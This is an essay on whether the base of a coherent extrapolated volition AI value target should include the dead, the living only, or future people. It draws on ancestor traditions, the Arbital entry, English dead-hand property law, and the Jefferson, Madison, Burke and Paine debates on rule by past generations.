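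People may have had a good reason to stop feeding their ancestors, though, if they no longer thought their ancestors were hungry. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis on a similar change, in which people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, not because their morals changed. But a change in factual beliefs can't fully explain why people stopped honoring the dead, because some respect for the dead never depended on such beliefs. In the third century BCE, the Confucian philosopher Xunzi defended mourning rites as an expression of human feeling, though he didn't think spirits were there to receive them.

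The larger difficulty is that ancestor traditions aren't egalitarian. A historian whom Gwern quotes at second hand writes that a dead Greek or Roman was thought to accept offerings only from his own descendants, so people owed these duties only to their own dead. The many people who died as children have no descendants to make offerings. The Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti, in *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), describes the "living-dead", who remain part of the family for as long as someone remembers them by name, usually four or five generations. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti built on this in the 1980s, arguing that people become persons by taking part in a community, and that the dead stop being persons once nobody remembers them. The *Analects* of Confucius calls a son filial if he keeps to his father's ways for three years after his father dies.

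A base built on Mbiti's description would reach back about 150 years and leave out all premodern people. It would also give most people a say only in the affairs of their own relatives. Indirect inclusion seems a better way to respect these traditions, because their living members could ask for their ancestors to count, on whatever terms the tradition sets.

### What an equal share would commit someone to

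Of these arguments, only the one from arbitrariness leads naturally to *equal* shares. Under the others, people get more weight if they had a larger stake, made sacrifices or are still remembered by someone. Anyone who relies on the arbitrariness argument has to give Genghis Khan the same share as each person his armies killed. Yudkowsky's base already includes living murderers, so this problem isn't specific to the dead. But the argument does rule out including only the admirable dead.

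The harder commitment is to future people, because if the date of someone's death is no reason to leave them out, it is difficult to see why their date of birth should be. Future people also have a better claim than the dead under the all-affected principle, because they will live with the results. They also start with less influence. A writer quoted in ConservativeHome's *Heresy of the week* (2014) points out that past generations already influence the present through the constitutions, borders and economic arrangements they left behind, while nothing comparable represents future generations.

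There are two replies to this. The first is that the dead had a chance to say what they wanted and future people haven't. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen make this point, but they treat it as a reason to represent future people indirectly, for example through an ombudsman, rather than to ignore them. The second is that the dead are a fixed set of real individuals, whereas which future people exist will depend on what the AI does. An AI that had to count future people could change its own goal by deciding who gets born. This is a serious practical problem, and it may justify leaving future people out of the first round. But a defender of the dead who relies on it has accepted that *when* someone exists can affect whether they count, which contradicts the arbitrariness argument.

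Including future people would also shrink the share held by the dead. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people are still to be born. With equal shares for everyone, the dead would fall from about nine tenths of the base to between 5% and 10%, too little to settle much by numbers alone. The living would hold less than 1%.

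## The case for counting only the living

Anyone who wants to count the dead has trouble explaining why future people shouldn't count too. A rule that counts only the living avoids this problem because it leaves both groups out of the first round and lets the living add either one later. That makes it milder than Thomas Jefferson's claim that the earth belongs to the living.

In 2004, the year the proposal appeared, a reader named Christian Rovner asked whether the AI would take "current and historical humans" as its data. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a detailed model of each individual mind, but he didn't address the word "historical".

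The entry on Arbital does answer the question, and it starts with two concessions. Some of the dead contributed to the project, such as I. J. Good, a statistician who predicted in the 1960s that machines would one day design better machines. The extrapolated wishes of the dead are also less likely to be alien than those of the other groups the entry leaves out. (Those are the other mammals and any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, many of whom might have values as strange to us as a parasitic wasp's.)

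The entry nevertheless argues for leaving the dead out. "The people who are still alive" is a simple group to define, and it includes everyone in the current political process. If it would be fair to include Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, a supermajority of the living can decide to do so once the AI has extrapolated them. If nobody includes Szilard, he won't be able to object.

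### A line that people can agree on

The entry calls this line a Schelling point. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and means an option that people settle on because it stands out, even if they can't discuss it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both wait under the big clock, even if it isn't the most comfortable place, because each expects the other to think of it.

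CEV needs something like this because people who want different futures might otherwise fight over who controls the AI. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, but both might agree to give it general rules of evidence and let it find the answer. They can agree more easily while neither knows the answer. Similarly, Alice will struggle to persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's, unless Carol has reason to think Alice's are closer to her own. The obvious compromise is to extrapolate everyone's wishes.

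Although "everybody" could still mean several things, counting each living person equally resembles an election, which also excludes the dead. The living are also much easier to count, because governments hold censuses of them, whereas the main estimates of how many people have died differ by a factor of two. If extrapolated values still varied by region or religion, adding another billion people to the estimate for ancient China or India would help some living groups and hurt others. Those groups would then have a reason to fight over ancient demography, and no census could settle the dispute. This is probably the best practical reason for leaving the dead out of the first round.

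The unnamed Arbital commenter who invented Dennis, the defender of the dead, objects to equal weights. The commenter writes that the natural way to avoid conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Under equal weights, almost every researcher, investor and regulator would have such a reason, because they would lose most of their current influence. The commenter also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk about it. The dictator could divide all resources equally or let everyone keep what they have, and people could justifiably object to either. A reply to the comment points to newly added sections of the entry, including one on why to include everyone, so Dennis may have partly prompted the passage about the dead.

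This criticism weakens the case for equal weights among the living, but it doesn't help Dennis. If people bargain according to their power, the dead get nothing unless somebody living bargains for them, as families that make offerings to their ancestors might. But if those families refuse to join without their ancestors, other people can refuse to join without animals or the unborn, and then nobody agrees on anything. A rule that counts only the living treats all these groups the same way, and each may ask for its addition later.

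All of this concerns what people would accept before the launch. It gives the builders a good reason to start with the living, but it doesn't show that the dead have a weaker claim. If the powerful would accept only a base of property owners, starting with that base might also prevent a war, but few people would conclude that tenants deserved to be left out.

### Leaving the repair to the living

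The entry's answer about Szilard relies on indirect inclusion. As an argument for starting with the living, it goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever chooses the first base may get it wrong, either by leaving out people who should count or by including people who shouldn't.
2. If leaving out the dead is a mistake, the living will see this once they know more and have thought for longer, and they will add the dead.
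3. If including the dead is a mistake, it may be permanent, because the dead will then help decide whether they stay.
4. It is better to risk a mistake that people can correct than one they can't.
5. So the first base should contain only the living.

The fourth premise matches Yudkowsky's reasoning about the rest of the design. He doesn't want the first procedure to have "already taken one-way steps". For example, he rejects an AI that starts by giving every individual their own wish, because individuals with separate wishes couldn't rewrite the rules that bind them all. A collective procedure could still decide to hand power to individuals.

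The second and third premises fit together poorly. The AI would extrapolate the dead in the same way as the living, so the dead would also know more and have thought for longer. If they don't belong in the base, they should be able to see that and agree to leave. The argument relies on reflection to correct the living's mistake but not the dead's, and it needs a reason for treating them differently.

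One possible reason is that the dead might keep worse values even after reflection. That depends on whether reflection makes people's values converge, and it is hard to reconcile with the concession that the dead are less alien than any other excluded group. Another is that people are reluctant to vote away their own influence. This seems true, but it counts equally against the second premise. Giving each dead person an equal share would cut each living person's share to between 7% and 13% of what it was.

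Yudkowsky accepts that an extrapolated majority could behave badly. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to remove the other 20% from the base, which he calls "a real possibility". He won't rule this out in advance, because he thinks tinkering with the procedure to get the right result would defeat its purpose. But if a majority might remove living people who are already in the base, it could easily fail to add dead people who aren't. His Last Judge, who could stop the AI, probably wouldn't help, because a living judge could look at a pleasant future without noticing that the dead had no part in choosing it.

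The online essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* argues that almost all powerful people, evil or not, have friends, people they love and would like to empower, and a sense of beauty that they share with most humans. If that is right, even a very small group whose values were counted might look after people outside it. Many living people have also lost someone they love and might want that person to count. But this kind of love extends back only two or three generations. Nobody alive loves a particular farmer who died in 1300, so if the living included him, it would have to be out of a general sense of fairness.

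Including the dead would be harder than the examples of Good and Szilard suggest. Both were twentieth-century scientists who left plenty of writing, and most people who care about AI would be glad to have their advice. The living might include Szilard but exclude a medieval peasant, who is far more typical of the dead, because they expect to disagree with her. The dead would then count only when the living expected to like their views, so including them would change very little.

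The voting threshold matters too. In Yudkowsky's essay, a majority of extrapolated volitions can extend the base, while the Arbital entry mentions a supermajority. If the threshold were two thirds, just over a third of the living could exclude all the dead. Timing could also cause trouble. Yudkowsky guesses that the first procedure will choose a successor with a bill of rights, which might bind every later system even if people change their minds. If the living wrote permanent rules before considering the dead, the dead would join after the most important decisions had been made.

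The builders could avoid that by having the AI first ask the extrapolated living who should count, then start again with whatever base they chose. This would at least stop the living from settling everything else first. But it adds a step, and Yudkowsky wants as few extra steps as possible in the first procedure, because each is a guess that may be wrong and may be hard to remove. It would also give anyone who feared the answer another reason to seize control before the launch.

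### Why not count only the programmers?

Indirect inclusion has a more basic problem, which the Arbital entry itself raises. If the living can be trusted to add whoever belongs, why not start with only the people who built the AI and trust them to add everyone else?

The entry comes to this question by way of the other mammals. It gives three reasons for leaving them out:

- People could be wrong that mammals should count. If they are right, their extrapolated selves will add them.
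- The extrapolated wishes of animals might turn out to be horrifying.
- Not everyone cares about animals, so those who do should spend some of their own influence on protecting them, rather than have the programmers fix the matter in advance.

The entry points out that the first two reasons would equally support programmers who wanted to leave out the rest of humanity. The programmers could be wrong that other people should count, and other people's extrapolated wishes might also contain something horrifying. The entry therefore relies mainly on the third reason, which it also uses against including the dead.

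Applied to the dead, the third reason means that people who want their ancestors to count should use their own share of influence to make that happen. This is fair if the dispute is only between living people with different tastes, but defenders of the dead think the ancestors have a claim of their own. If they do, the third reason is like telling a woman that she can vote only if her husband cares enough to spend some of his influence on it. The third reason therefore works only if the dead aren't claimants, which is what the two sides disagree about.

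Yudkowsky has a separate argument against counting only the programmers. He imagines programmers from al-Qaeda who are careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to count only Muslims would be pointless, because he wouldn't listen. The best advice they could expect him to take is to count the whole world, so they should follow it themselves. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about anyone who wants to own the world. He will delete people's own names from their advice before he reads it, so they have to recommend a rule without knowing that it favours them.

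The living-only rule would look much less attractive to someone who also didn't know when he lived. If he were equally likely to be any human born so far, the rule would probably not count him. A Sumerian would advise a programmer of the 2020s to count the dead for the same reason that the al-Qaeda programmers would advise an American to count Muslims.

Yudkowsky uses this test to avoid giving "modern-day humans" a motive to fight over the AI, so he could reply that it doesn't cover the Sumerians, who are dead and can't fight. But that reply makes the inability to cause trouble the main difference between the dead and anyone else the programmers might leave out.

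Another part of the Arbital entry gives a reason not to stop there. To deal with a selfish majority, it suggests that the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors should check the result and answer only yes or no. If the answer is no, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out anyone who, given unchecked power, would not extrapolate other people's wishes or care about their welfare. The entry calls this poetic justice, since people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others do the same to them. The living already have unchecked power over the dead, so someone who ignores the dead *because* they can't retaliate is reasoning in much the way this filter is meant to catch. Whether the filter should apply here depends on whether the dead have any welfare left to care about.

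### People who can't protest

The remark that Szilard won't rebuke anyone can't be the whole reason for excluding him, because the Arbital entry includes several groups who can't rebuke anyone either: very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients who can be revived. (Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them.) The entry gives four reasons for counting these groups.

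The first argument is that ignoring powerless living people seems much more like being a jerk than ignoring powerless dead people does. Many readers will agree, but this is an intuition about the point in dispute, so it won't persuade someone who doesn't share it.

The second reason is that these people will live in the future the AI shapes. This is a much better reason, and it has nothing to do with protest. A baby may have to live with the results for a century, but so may people born after the launch, whom the rule leaves out.

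Cryonics patients fit the second reason least well. The law treats them as dead, and they will be present in the future only if somebody revives them. That may depend on what the AI does, which in turn depends on who is in the base. If the prospect of revival is enough to include someone, the boundary falls between people whose minds a future technology could restore and people whose minds it couldn't, rather than between the living and the dead. Nobody knows yet where that boundary is.

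The third reason is that relatives might take offence. This applies to many of the recently dead, but not to an uncontacted tribe, whose close relatives are presumably in the tribe and haven't heard of AI either. A widow could well be angrier about her husband's exclusion than about that of a tribe she has never met.

The fourth reason is that including these groups keeps the boundary simple. "Everyone alive" is simpler than "everyone alive except babies and people in remote forests", because the exceptions would need their own definitions. "Everyone who has ever lived" is almost as short, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide how far back in evolution humanity begins.

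The better reasons for including the powerless are that they have a stake in the future and that exceptions are messy. Both could justify leaving out most of the dead without appealing to who can complain. Defenders of the living-only view would do better to drop the argument that the dead can't object, because it implies that killing a group before the AI's launch would remove the objection to ignoring them.

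Counting only the people alive at launch would give each faction a slight incentive to kill its rivals beforehand. The added danger is probably small, since people who want to kill their rivals already have plenty of other motives, but it works against the rule's purpose of reducing the reasons to fight over the AI.

### Dying the day before the launch

Suppose a woman called Ines knows she is dying. She spends her last year explaining to an AI what she values and why, and she agrees to a detailed brain scan. She dies on Tuesday evening, and the builders launch the superintelligence on Wednesday morning. The superintelligence could extrapolate her wishes more reliably than those of nearly anyone alive, but the living-only rule excludes her, just as it excludes the twin who died the evening before the AI fixed its target.

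The usual practical objections to including the dead don't apply to Ines. Nobody has to guess at her values, her wishes are no more alien than those of everyone in the base because she grew up in the same world, and adding her wouldn't let the dead outvote anybody. The reasons on Arbital would justify including her if the scan is good enough to bring her back, since she is then in much the same position as a cryonics patient, but not if it is only good enough to predict what she would want. It is odd to draw the line there, because CEV requires only an approximate model of a living person's mind.

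Excluding Ines might do little harm. A line has to fall somewhere, and her children are in the base and can ask on her behalf. But the launch may be the wrong moment to draw that line. The Arbital entry presents CEV as something that people can agree on *now*, so that whoever builds the AI later will follow it. Years could pass in between, and hundreds of millions of people might die. Someone who is 85 has little reason to support a rule that will probably drop her before it takes effect.

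A better rule for this purpose would count everyone who was alive at any time between the agreement and the launch. The old and the sick would count even if they died before the launch, and nobody could shrink a rival group's share by killing its members. The rule would still be simple, since it would need only one more date.

This rule would include Ines and exclude a farmer who died in 1300, because nobody made an agreement while he was alive. But it would also give some dead people a full share, so it could no longer exclude the farmer for being dead. It would have to exclude him because he had no part in the agreement, and infants and uncontacted tribes had no part in it either.

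## The objection to rule by the dead in property law and constitutional thought

Yudkowsky's rule leaves out a farmer who died in 1300 mainly because the living are a simpler group to start with, and they can add him later. The *dead-hand objection*, that the dead have no right to control the living, would exclude him on principle. English lawyers began arguing about the dead hand in the thirteenth century, over land. The argument later spread to national debts and constitutions, and much of it concerns things other than death.

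### Owners who never die

"Dead hand" translates *mortmain*, the old term for land that belonged to the Church and similar bodies. A lord in medieval England made money when his tenants died. The heir paid to take over the land, and if the heir was a child, the lord ran the estate and kept the profits until the child grew up. If there was no heir, the lord got the land back. A monastery never died and never had a child heir, so when a tenant gave land to one, the lord lost this income permanently. A statute of 1279 banned such gifts and let the lord seize the land, although the Crown later sold exemptions. Parliament abolished the last of the mortmain laws in 1960.

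The lords objected to an owner that could hold land forever, and their complaint had little to do with what dead donors wanted. People only later used "the dead hand" for donors who tied up property for generations by attaching conditions to it. An AI with a fixed target that included the dead would raise both worries, since it might run forever and would act partly on dead people's wishes.

### A time limit on wills

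Judges limited donors' control over future ownership through the *rule against perpetuities*, which they developed from the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682 onwards. A future gift in a will is valid only if it is certain from the start that someone's right to it will either be confirmed or fail no later than 21 years after the death of a person who was alive when the will took effect (a *life in being*).

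Suppose George dies in 1850. His will leaves his house to his daughter Anna for her lifetime, and then to the first of her children to reach 25. Anna has one son, who is three. Under the traditional rule, the gift to the grandchild is void. Anna might have a second child in 1852, and she and her son might both die in 1853. The second child would then turn 25 in 1877, 24 years after those deaths and three years too late. Judges applying the rule strike out the gift at once, however unlikely these events are, because they consider only what could happen. If George had written 21 instead of 25, the gift would have been valid, because any child of Anna's who reaches 21 must do so within 21 years of her death.

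The rule gives George control while people he might have known are alive and the next generation grows up. If the life in being is a newborn who lives to 90, that control can last 111 years. Drafters learned to name all the living descendants of a king or queen as the lives in being, because someone in such a large family was likely to reach a great age.

Property law always gave the dead a say, but only for a limited time. This is closer to giving them a limited share than to excluding them. But that time limit would have ended the farmer's influence centuries ago.

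### Peter Thellusson's savings plan

A person who stays within the time limit can still gain a great deal of control by requiring that income be saved rather than spent. Peter Thellusson, a rich London merchant, died in July 1797. He left his family a small part of his fortune and put the rest in trust, about £600,000 and land that brought in several thousand pounds a year. The trustees had to reinvest all the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. They would then divide the fund among the senior male descendants of his three sons.

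At 5% compound interest, £600,000 grows to £1.7 million after 21 years and £23 million after 75. Thellusson's family challenged his will in court, but the will complied with the rule against perpetuities because the trust would end with the last life in being. The Lord Chancellor upheld it in 1799, and the House of Lords agreed in *Thellusson v Woodford* in 1805.

Parliament passed the Accumulations Act 1800 without waiting for the appeal. The Act limited how long a will could make trustees save up income, usually to 21 years after the death, with a few alternatives such as the period until an heir came of age. It came too late to apply to Thellusson's will. The last of his grandsons who had been alive in 1797 died in 1856, 59 years later, by which time £600,000 at 5% should have become £10.7 million. But legal costs and poor management had used up most of the growth, and the heirs received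 not much more than he had left.

Thellusson's share could grow because his trustees could save all of its income, while the living spend part of theirs every year. An AI that gave everyone who ever lived an account to spend on their own wishes would have this problem on a huge scale, because the living would draw on their accounts for food and housing while the accounts of the dead compounded. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) avoids this because it gives people a weight in a joint decision, which doesn't grow over time, instead of separate budgets.

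### Asking what the donor would want now

Conditions on a gift can also go out of date. When the purpose of a charitable gift becomes impossible, a court may redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help people who had escaped from it. By the time the Massachusetts courts dealt with the will, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. In 1867 the state's highest court decided that the first sum should help educate freed people in the South and that the second should go to poor black people in and around Boston. Jackson had asked for neither, but he may well have approved.

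In another case, judges could follow the donor's values only by ending his gift. Augustus Bacon, a US senator from Georgia who died in 1914, left land to the city of Macon for a park that only white people could use. After federal courts ruled in the 1960s that the park could not stay segregated, Georgia's courts had to decide whether to drop the racial condition or close the park. They concluded that Bacon would have preferred no park to an integrated one, and the land went to his heirs. The US Supreme Court upheld their decision in 1970.

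Cy-près is the nearest thing in law to extrapolating a dead person's volition, and these cases show where CEV would go further. The Georgia judges took Bacon's opinions about race as fixed and asked what followed from them. CEV would extrapolate those opinions too, and a better-informed Bacon might have wanted the park to stay open. If he did not, CEV would still give his extrapolated wish as much weight as anyone else's, whereas the law had already made it impossible to run the park on his terms.

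### The return of very long trusts

The limits on private trusts have weakened. In 2010, England and Wales adopted a fixed period of 125 years for new trusts and removed the cap on saving up income for most non-charitable trusts. Thellusson's scheme could now lawfully run for more than twice as long as it did, and £600,000 at 5% would grow to £267 million over the full period. In the United States, South Dakota abolished its rule against perpetuities in 1983. Many other states have since allowed trusts that last for centuries or forever, largely because they compete for trust business and long trusts can save rich families tax.

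The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that tries to clarify and improve the law, has proposed bringing the limits back. Shepard, in *Which the Deader Hand*, argues against this, saying that the old rule mostly addressed problems, such as land nobody could sell, that other changes have since solved or reduced. He thinks the remaining problems need a more precise remedy than the old rule, which he compares to a medieval barber's amputation saw.

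If Shepard is right, much of the older complaint was about resources getting stuck. A modern trustee can usually sell a farm and buy shares, so a 200-year trust need not keep any particular field out of use. But the trust still lets someone who died long ago decide who benefits. This problem matters more for a value target, because an AI that counted the dead could use resources efficiently while pursuing ends that the living hadn't chosen.

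The retreat also suggests that not everyone accepts the dead-hand objection, since legislators who thought control by the dead was simply wrong would not compete to offer perpetual trusts.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated 6 September 1789, is the most famous statement of the objection. Jefferson wrote it when France was preparing a new constitution. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". *Usufruct* is a right to use something and enjoy what it produces without using it up. The dead, he wrote, have neither powers nor rights over the earth. A man's heirs or creditors get his land under the laws of their own society, and he has no natural right to decide who gets it after he dies.

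Jefferson then worked out how long a generation could bind itself. He began with an imaginary society in which everyone is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. At 21 these people can take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Any longer debt would fall on people who hadn't agreed to it.

Real people are born and die all the time, so Jefferson needed a different cut-off, and he chose the moment when a majority of the adults who made a decision would be dead. To find it, he used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that recorded the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at those ages. It would have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

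Jefferson concluded that no nation could validly borrow for longer than 19 years. In one of his examples, Louis XV's generation borrows money from Genoa and spends it on eating and drinking. It pays no interest for 19 years, after which France owes 12⅝% a year forever. (Jefferson doesn't explain the figure, but a debt growing at 5% for 19 years reaches about 2.5 times its original size, and 5% of that is about 12.6% of the original.) He thought the next generation would owe nothing, because by the law of nature one generation stands to another as one independent nation to another.

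Jefferson applied the same limit to constitutions and ordinary laws, which he thought naturally expired after 19 years. Enforcing them longer, he wrote, was "an act of force, and not of right". He also thought the principle bore on a question of mortmain, whether France could redirect land given long ago in perpetuity to the church, hospitals and colleges.

Jefferson anticipated the reply that people who dislike an old law can repeal it. Repeal would be as good as expiry only if a majority could always get its way, he wrote, and no form of government allows that. The people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery corrupt their assemblies. An old law can therefore survive even if most people would never have passed it.

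### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790. He called Jefferson's idea a great one but explained why it wouldn't work.

If constitutions expired, he argued, governments would lose the respect that comes with age, factions would form around each renewal, and a country might have no government between constitutions. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would lapse with them. People would fight over whether to revive or rewrite those rights, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

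Madison's argument about debts is more interesting for a value target, because it concerns what the living owe. If the earth is nature's gift to the living, he wrote, they have a claim to it only in its natural state. The living owe a debt for the improvements they benefit from, such as the marshes the dead drained and the roads they built, and can settle it only by carrying out the wishes that came with those improvements. Some debts, such as a loan to fight off an invasion, also benefit later people more than the borrowers. As a test of fairness, he proposed that the burdens one generation passes on should not exceed the benefits.

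This gives some of the dead a narrow claim, covering only wishes attached to a benefit, as when someone pays for a hospital and asks that it treat the poor. A medieval farmer who cleared a field attached no terms to it, so the claim doesn't cover his views on marriage.

Madison thought society couldn't function without *tacit assent*, the idea that people accept existing laws if they don't object to them. Jefferson would have let a majority bind a minority for 19 years, but Madison asked what gives a majority that right. He thought it must rest on an earlier agreement to accept majority rule, which nobody born later took part in. So if the dead have no authority over people who never expressly consented, a living majority has none over them either.

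Madison still liked Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation", because it might stop people from placing unfair burdens on their successors.

### Burke's partnership and Paine's answer

Edmund Burke, a British politician who opposed the French Revolution, gave the dead a larger role. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he called society a partnership in science, art and virtue. He argued that no single generation can finish such work, so the partnership includes the living, the dead and people not yet born. He also thought that each person's stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on what nations had learned over the centuries.

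Thomas Paine replied to Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791). Burke had relied on an English parliament that, a century earlier, had promised obedience to William and Mary on behalf of its descendants forever. Paine argued that no parliament has this power, and called governing from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He distrusted long-lasting power in general and, according to Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025), also objected to the long terms that the new US Constitution gave senators.

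Paine accepted that a law stays in force until it is repealed, and he took the failure to repeal it as consent, which is close to Madison's view. So he didn't think old laws stopped being valid after 19 years. He objected to laws whose makers claimed they could never be repealed.

Burke offers limited support for counting the dead, because extrapolation discards much of what he valued. He trusted customs because they had survived long use, and partly because he distrusted anyone's reasoning from first principles. A medieval weaver extrapolated to know modern physics and to have reconsidered her religion no longer represents custom. She is another individual with what Burke considered a small stock of reason, although there would be billions like her. Burke also described society as a partnership that includes the unborn, so that idea can't justify a base of only the living and the dead.

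### Rules that help the living govern themselves

American lawyers still argue about the dead hand, usually because judges strike down a new law for conflicting with what part of the Constitution meant to the people who adopted it. Moore (1996), in *The Dead Hand of Constitutional Tradition*, rejects arguments for treating such meanings as conclusive. Coan (2020), in *The Dead Hand Revisited*, finds the best replies to Jefferson's objection inadequate.

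One reply is that the dead do not rule anyone. Easterbrook (1998), a federal appeals judge, points out in *Textualism and the Dead Hand* that last year's Congress is as "dead" as the tenth Congress. If laws lapsed with the legislature that passed them, no legislature could achieve much. He argues that the living enforce old laws because doing so is useful to them, not because of what the legislators who passed them wanted. People who lose a vote today accept the result because they want their opponents to do the same after losing.

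Easterbrook's argument works well for constitutions, but it doesn't support including the dead in the base as claimants. If old laws bind because the living want them to, the dead should count in a value target when the living want them to, which is indirect inclusion.

A related reply is that fixed rules give the living more power over their own affairs. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how popular consent can be reconciled with a constitution that limits what people may later consent to. He answers that a democracy needs settled rules before it can decide anything. If people had to agree on how to hold an election before every election, they would have little time left for the issues. A 1995 version of the paper contrasts *negative constitutionalism*, the view that a constitution limits democracy, with *positive constitutionalism*, the view that it supports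 democracy.

Supporters of precommitment often cite Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Ulysses bound only himself, while the founders of a state also bind people who haven't been born. Rothwell (2025) disputes the assumption behind this criticism, that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If she is right, the fact that the living didn't choose a rule doesn't settle whether it binds them, and some other argument is needed to settle it.

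Holmes's reply is strongest for rules about procedure, such as how long a senator serves, where having some answer matters more than having the best one. It is much weaker for moral questions, where people care more about getting the answer right. A defender of a value target could use it to justify a lasting method for combining people's wishes, but not to justify giving weight to what someone in 1300 thought about divorce.

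How much a rule from the past restricts people depends largely on how hard it is to change. Law & Liberty's *There's No Such Thing as a Constitutional Free Lunch* argues that the general dead-hand objection would rule out having a constitution at all, and that narrower objections, such as to a very difficult amendment process, have to be judged on the details. A ban on amendment worked out badly in Honduras, whose 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and prohibited any change to that limit. *Dead Hand Constitutionalism* explains that the drafters knew officials sometimes change the law to stay in power. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, who had been pressing for a vote on writing a new constitution. In 2015 the Supreme Court set the limit aside, and a sitting president won a second term two years later. People got around a rule they couldn't lawfully change, but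 they might not be able to get around a superintelligence.

Samaha (2008), in *Dead Hand Arguments and Constitutional Interpretation*, warns against drawing too much from these debates. He argues that the reason for obeying a constitution helps to identify what counts as law but is otherwise only weakly connected to how judges should read it, although many scholars think it determines the correct reading. He suspects that the more convincing a theory of constitutional authority is, the less it implies about interpretation. Such a theory can still help rank sources of law when they conflict.

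Something similar seems true of a value target. An argument for including the dead doesn't determine how far the AI should extrapolate their wishes, or whether a Sumerian should "grow up" among Sumerians or among everyone. It is more useful when the wishes of the dead and the living conflict. If the dead belong in the base only because their views are evidence about what is good, for instance, there is no reason to let those views override what the living want for their own lives.

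### An old command and an updated wish

Jefferson and Paine objected to commands that stay the same while the world changes, but the AI would revise an extrapolated wish in light of everything that has happened since the person died. A donor who in 1861 wanted to end slavery wouldn't still be funding pamphlets against it. If Thellusson could have seen that his plan would produce 60 years of lawsuits and hardly any extra money, he would presumably have changed his will.

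This answers the complaint that the dead don't know enough about present conditions, but not the complaint that they have no right to decide. A foreign government that understood a country's problems perfectly could give it excellent advice but would have no right to pass its laws. Jefferson compared generations to independent nations for much the same reason.

Comparing the dead to a foreign nation doesn't suit CEV very well, though, because CEV ignores national independence. It counts the extrapolated wishes of Peruvians in deciding what happens in Norway, and vice versa. The comparison therefore looks like a reason to count the wishes of the dead too. Someone who accepts CEV but wants to exclude the dead has to argue instead that the dead, unlike foreigners, have no stake in the outcome.

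### Who could repeal a target

Old laws are easier to tolerate when people can repeal them. In Yudkowsky's design, the programmers must never adjust a running CEV. They may keep an off switch for a while, but he thinks they must eventually make their last decision, with the AI "set irrevocably in motion". After that, the target can change only if the extrapolated people in the base want it to.

Jefferson complained that factions, bribery and unequal representation stop a majority from repealing laws it opposes. An AI could work out what people wanted without these obstacles, so in one respect it would improve on the situation he described.

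But it would do so only for the people in the base. The US Constitution is hard to amend, but its dead framers have no vote on amendments. If the dead had equal shares, they would help write the rules and also hold about nine tenths of the weight whenever anyone proposed to change them, which is far more power than the Constitution gives its framers. Yudkowsky's essay also suggests that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he later suspected that this rule belonged in a finished society rather than in the first procedure. Under such a rule, the dead could block a change with less agreement among themselves than they would need to make one.

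A target that people could repeal in practice would remove most of this worry. For example, the dead might have equal shares in the AI's first recommendations while the living kept the sole right to change the system. Jefferson might still object, but Paine would have less reason to.

### Stake, accountability and consent

The objection that the dead have no stake carries over best to AI, because teaching a model of the farmer doesn't give the farmer himself anything to lose. This objection fails only if events after death can be bad for the dead.

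Someone with no stake in a matter can still have useful judgement about it. Courts remove jurors who stand to gain from a verdict. The dead have no stake in a dispute between two living groups, which makes them poor candidates for ruling either group but might make them good judges of the dispute. The objection is therefore stronger against treating the dead as claimants with interests of their own than against consulting them.

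Accountability doesn't neatly separate the living from the dead. Nobody can argue with a dead farmer or vote him out of office, and the same is true of the extrapolated version of a living neighbour. Yudkowsky guesses that a CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, so the living would have trouble challenging what it inferred about anyone.

The living would have one advantage because they go on making decisions. Yudkowsky says that a person's present choices count for something in their volition, and he expects the system to move towards direct voting as people grow wise enough to want what their better-informed selves would want. The dead can never make that change. If the AI kept extrapolating them after everyone else had started voting, the living would never be fully in charge. If it stopped, the dead would have had only a temporary share. Yudkowsky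 wants to keep humanity "ultimately in charge of its own destiny", which fits a temporary share much better than a permanent one.

Lack of consent is the weakest part of the objection. The living haven't agreed to share influence with the dead, but they haven't agreed to share it with one another either, and nobody will ask eight billion people before the AI is launched. Madison's reply to Jefferson applies here. A standard of consent strict enough to exclude the dead would leave the AI with no authority over anybody. People born after the launch would have the strongest complaint about lack of consent, because the target will govern their whole lives and they had no part in setting it.

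### The living as the next dead hand

Their complaint would be against the people who are alive now. On the day of the launch, a base of the living gives power to people who will have to live with the results. A century later most of them may be dead, and the same base would then be a case of rule by the dead. (If the AI put an end to ageing, they might still be around, but everyone born in the meantime would still have started with no share.)

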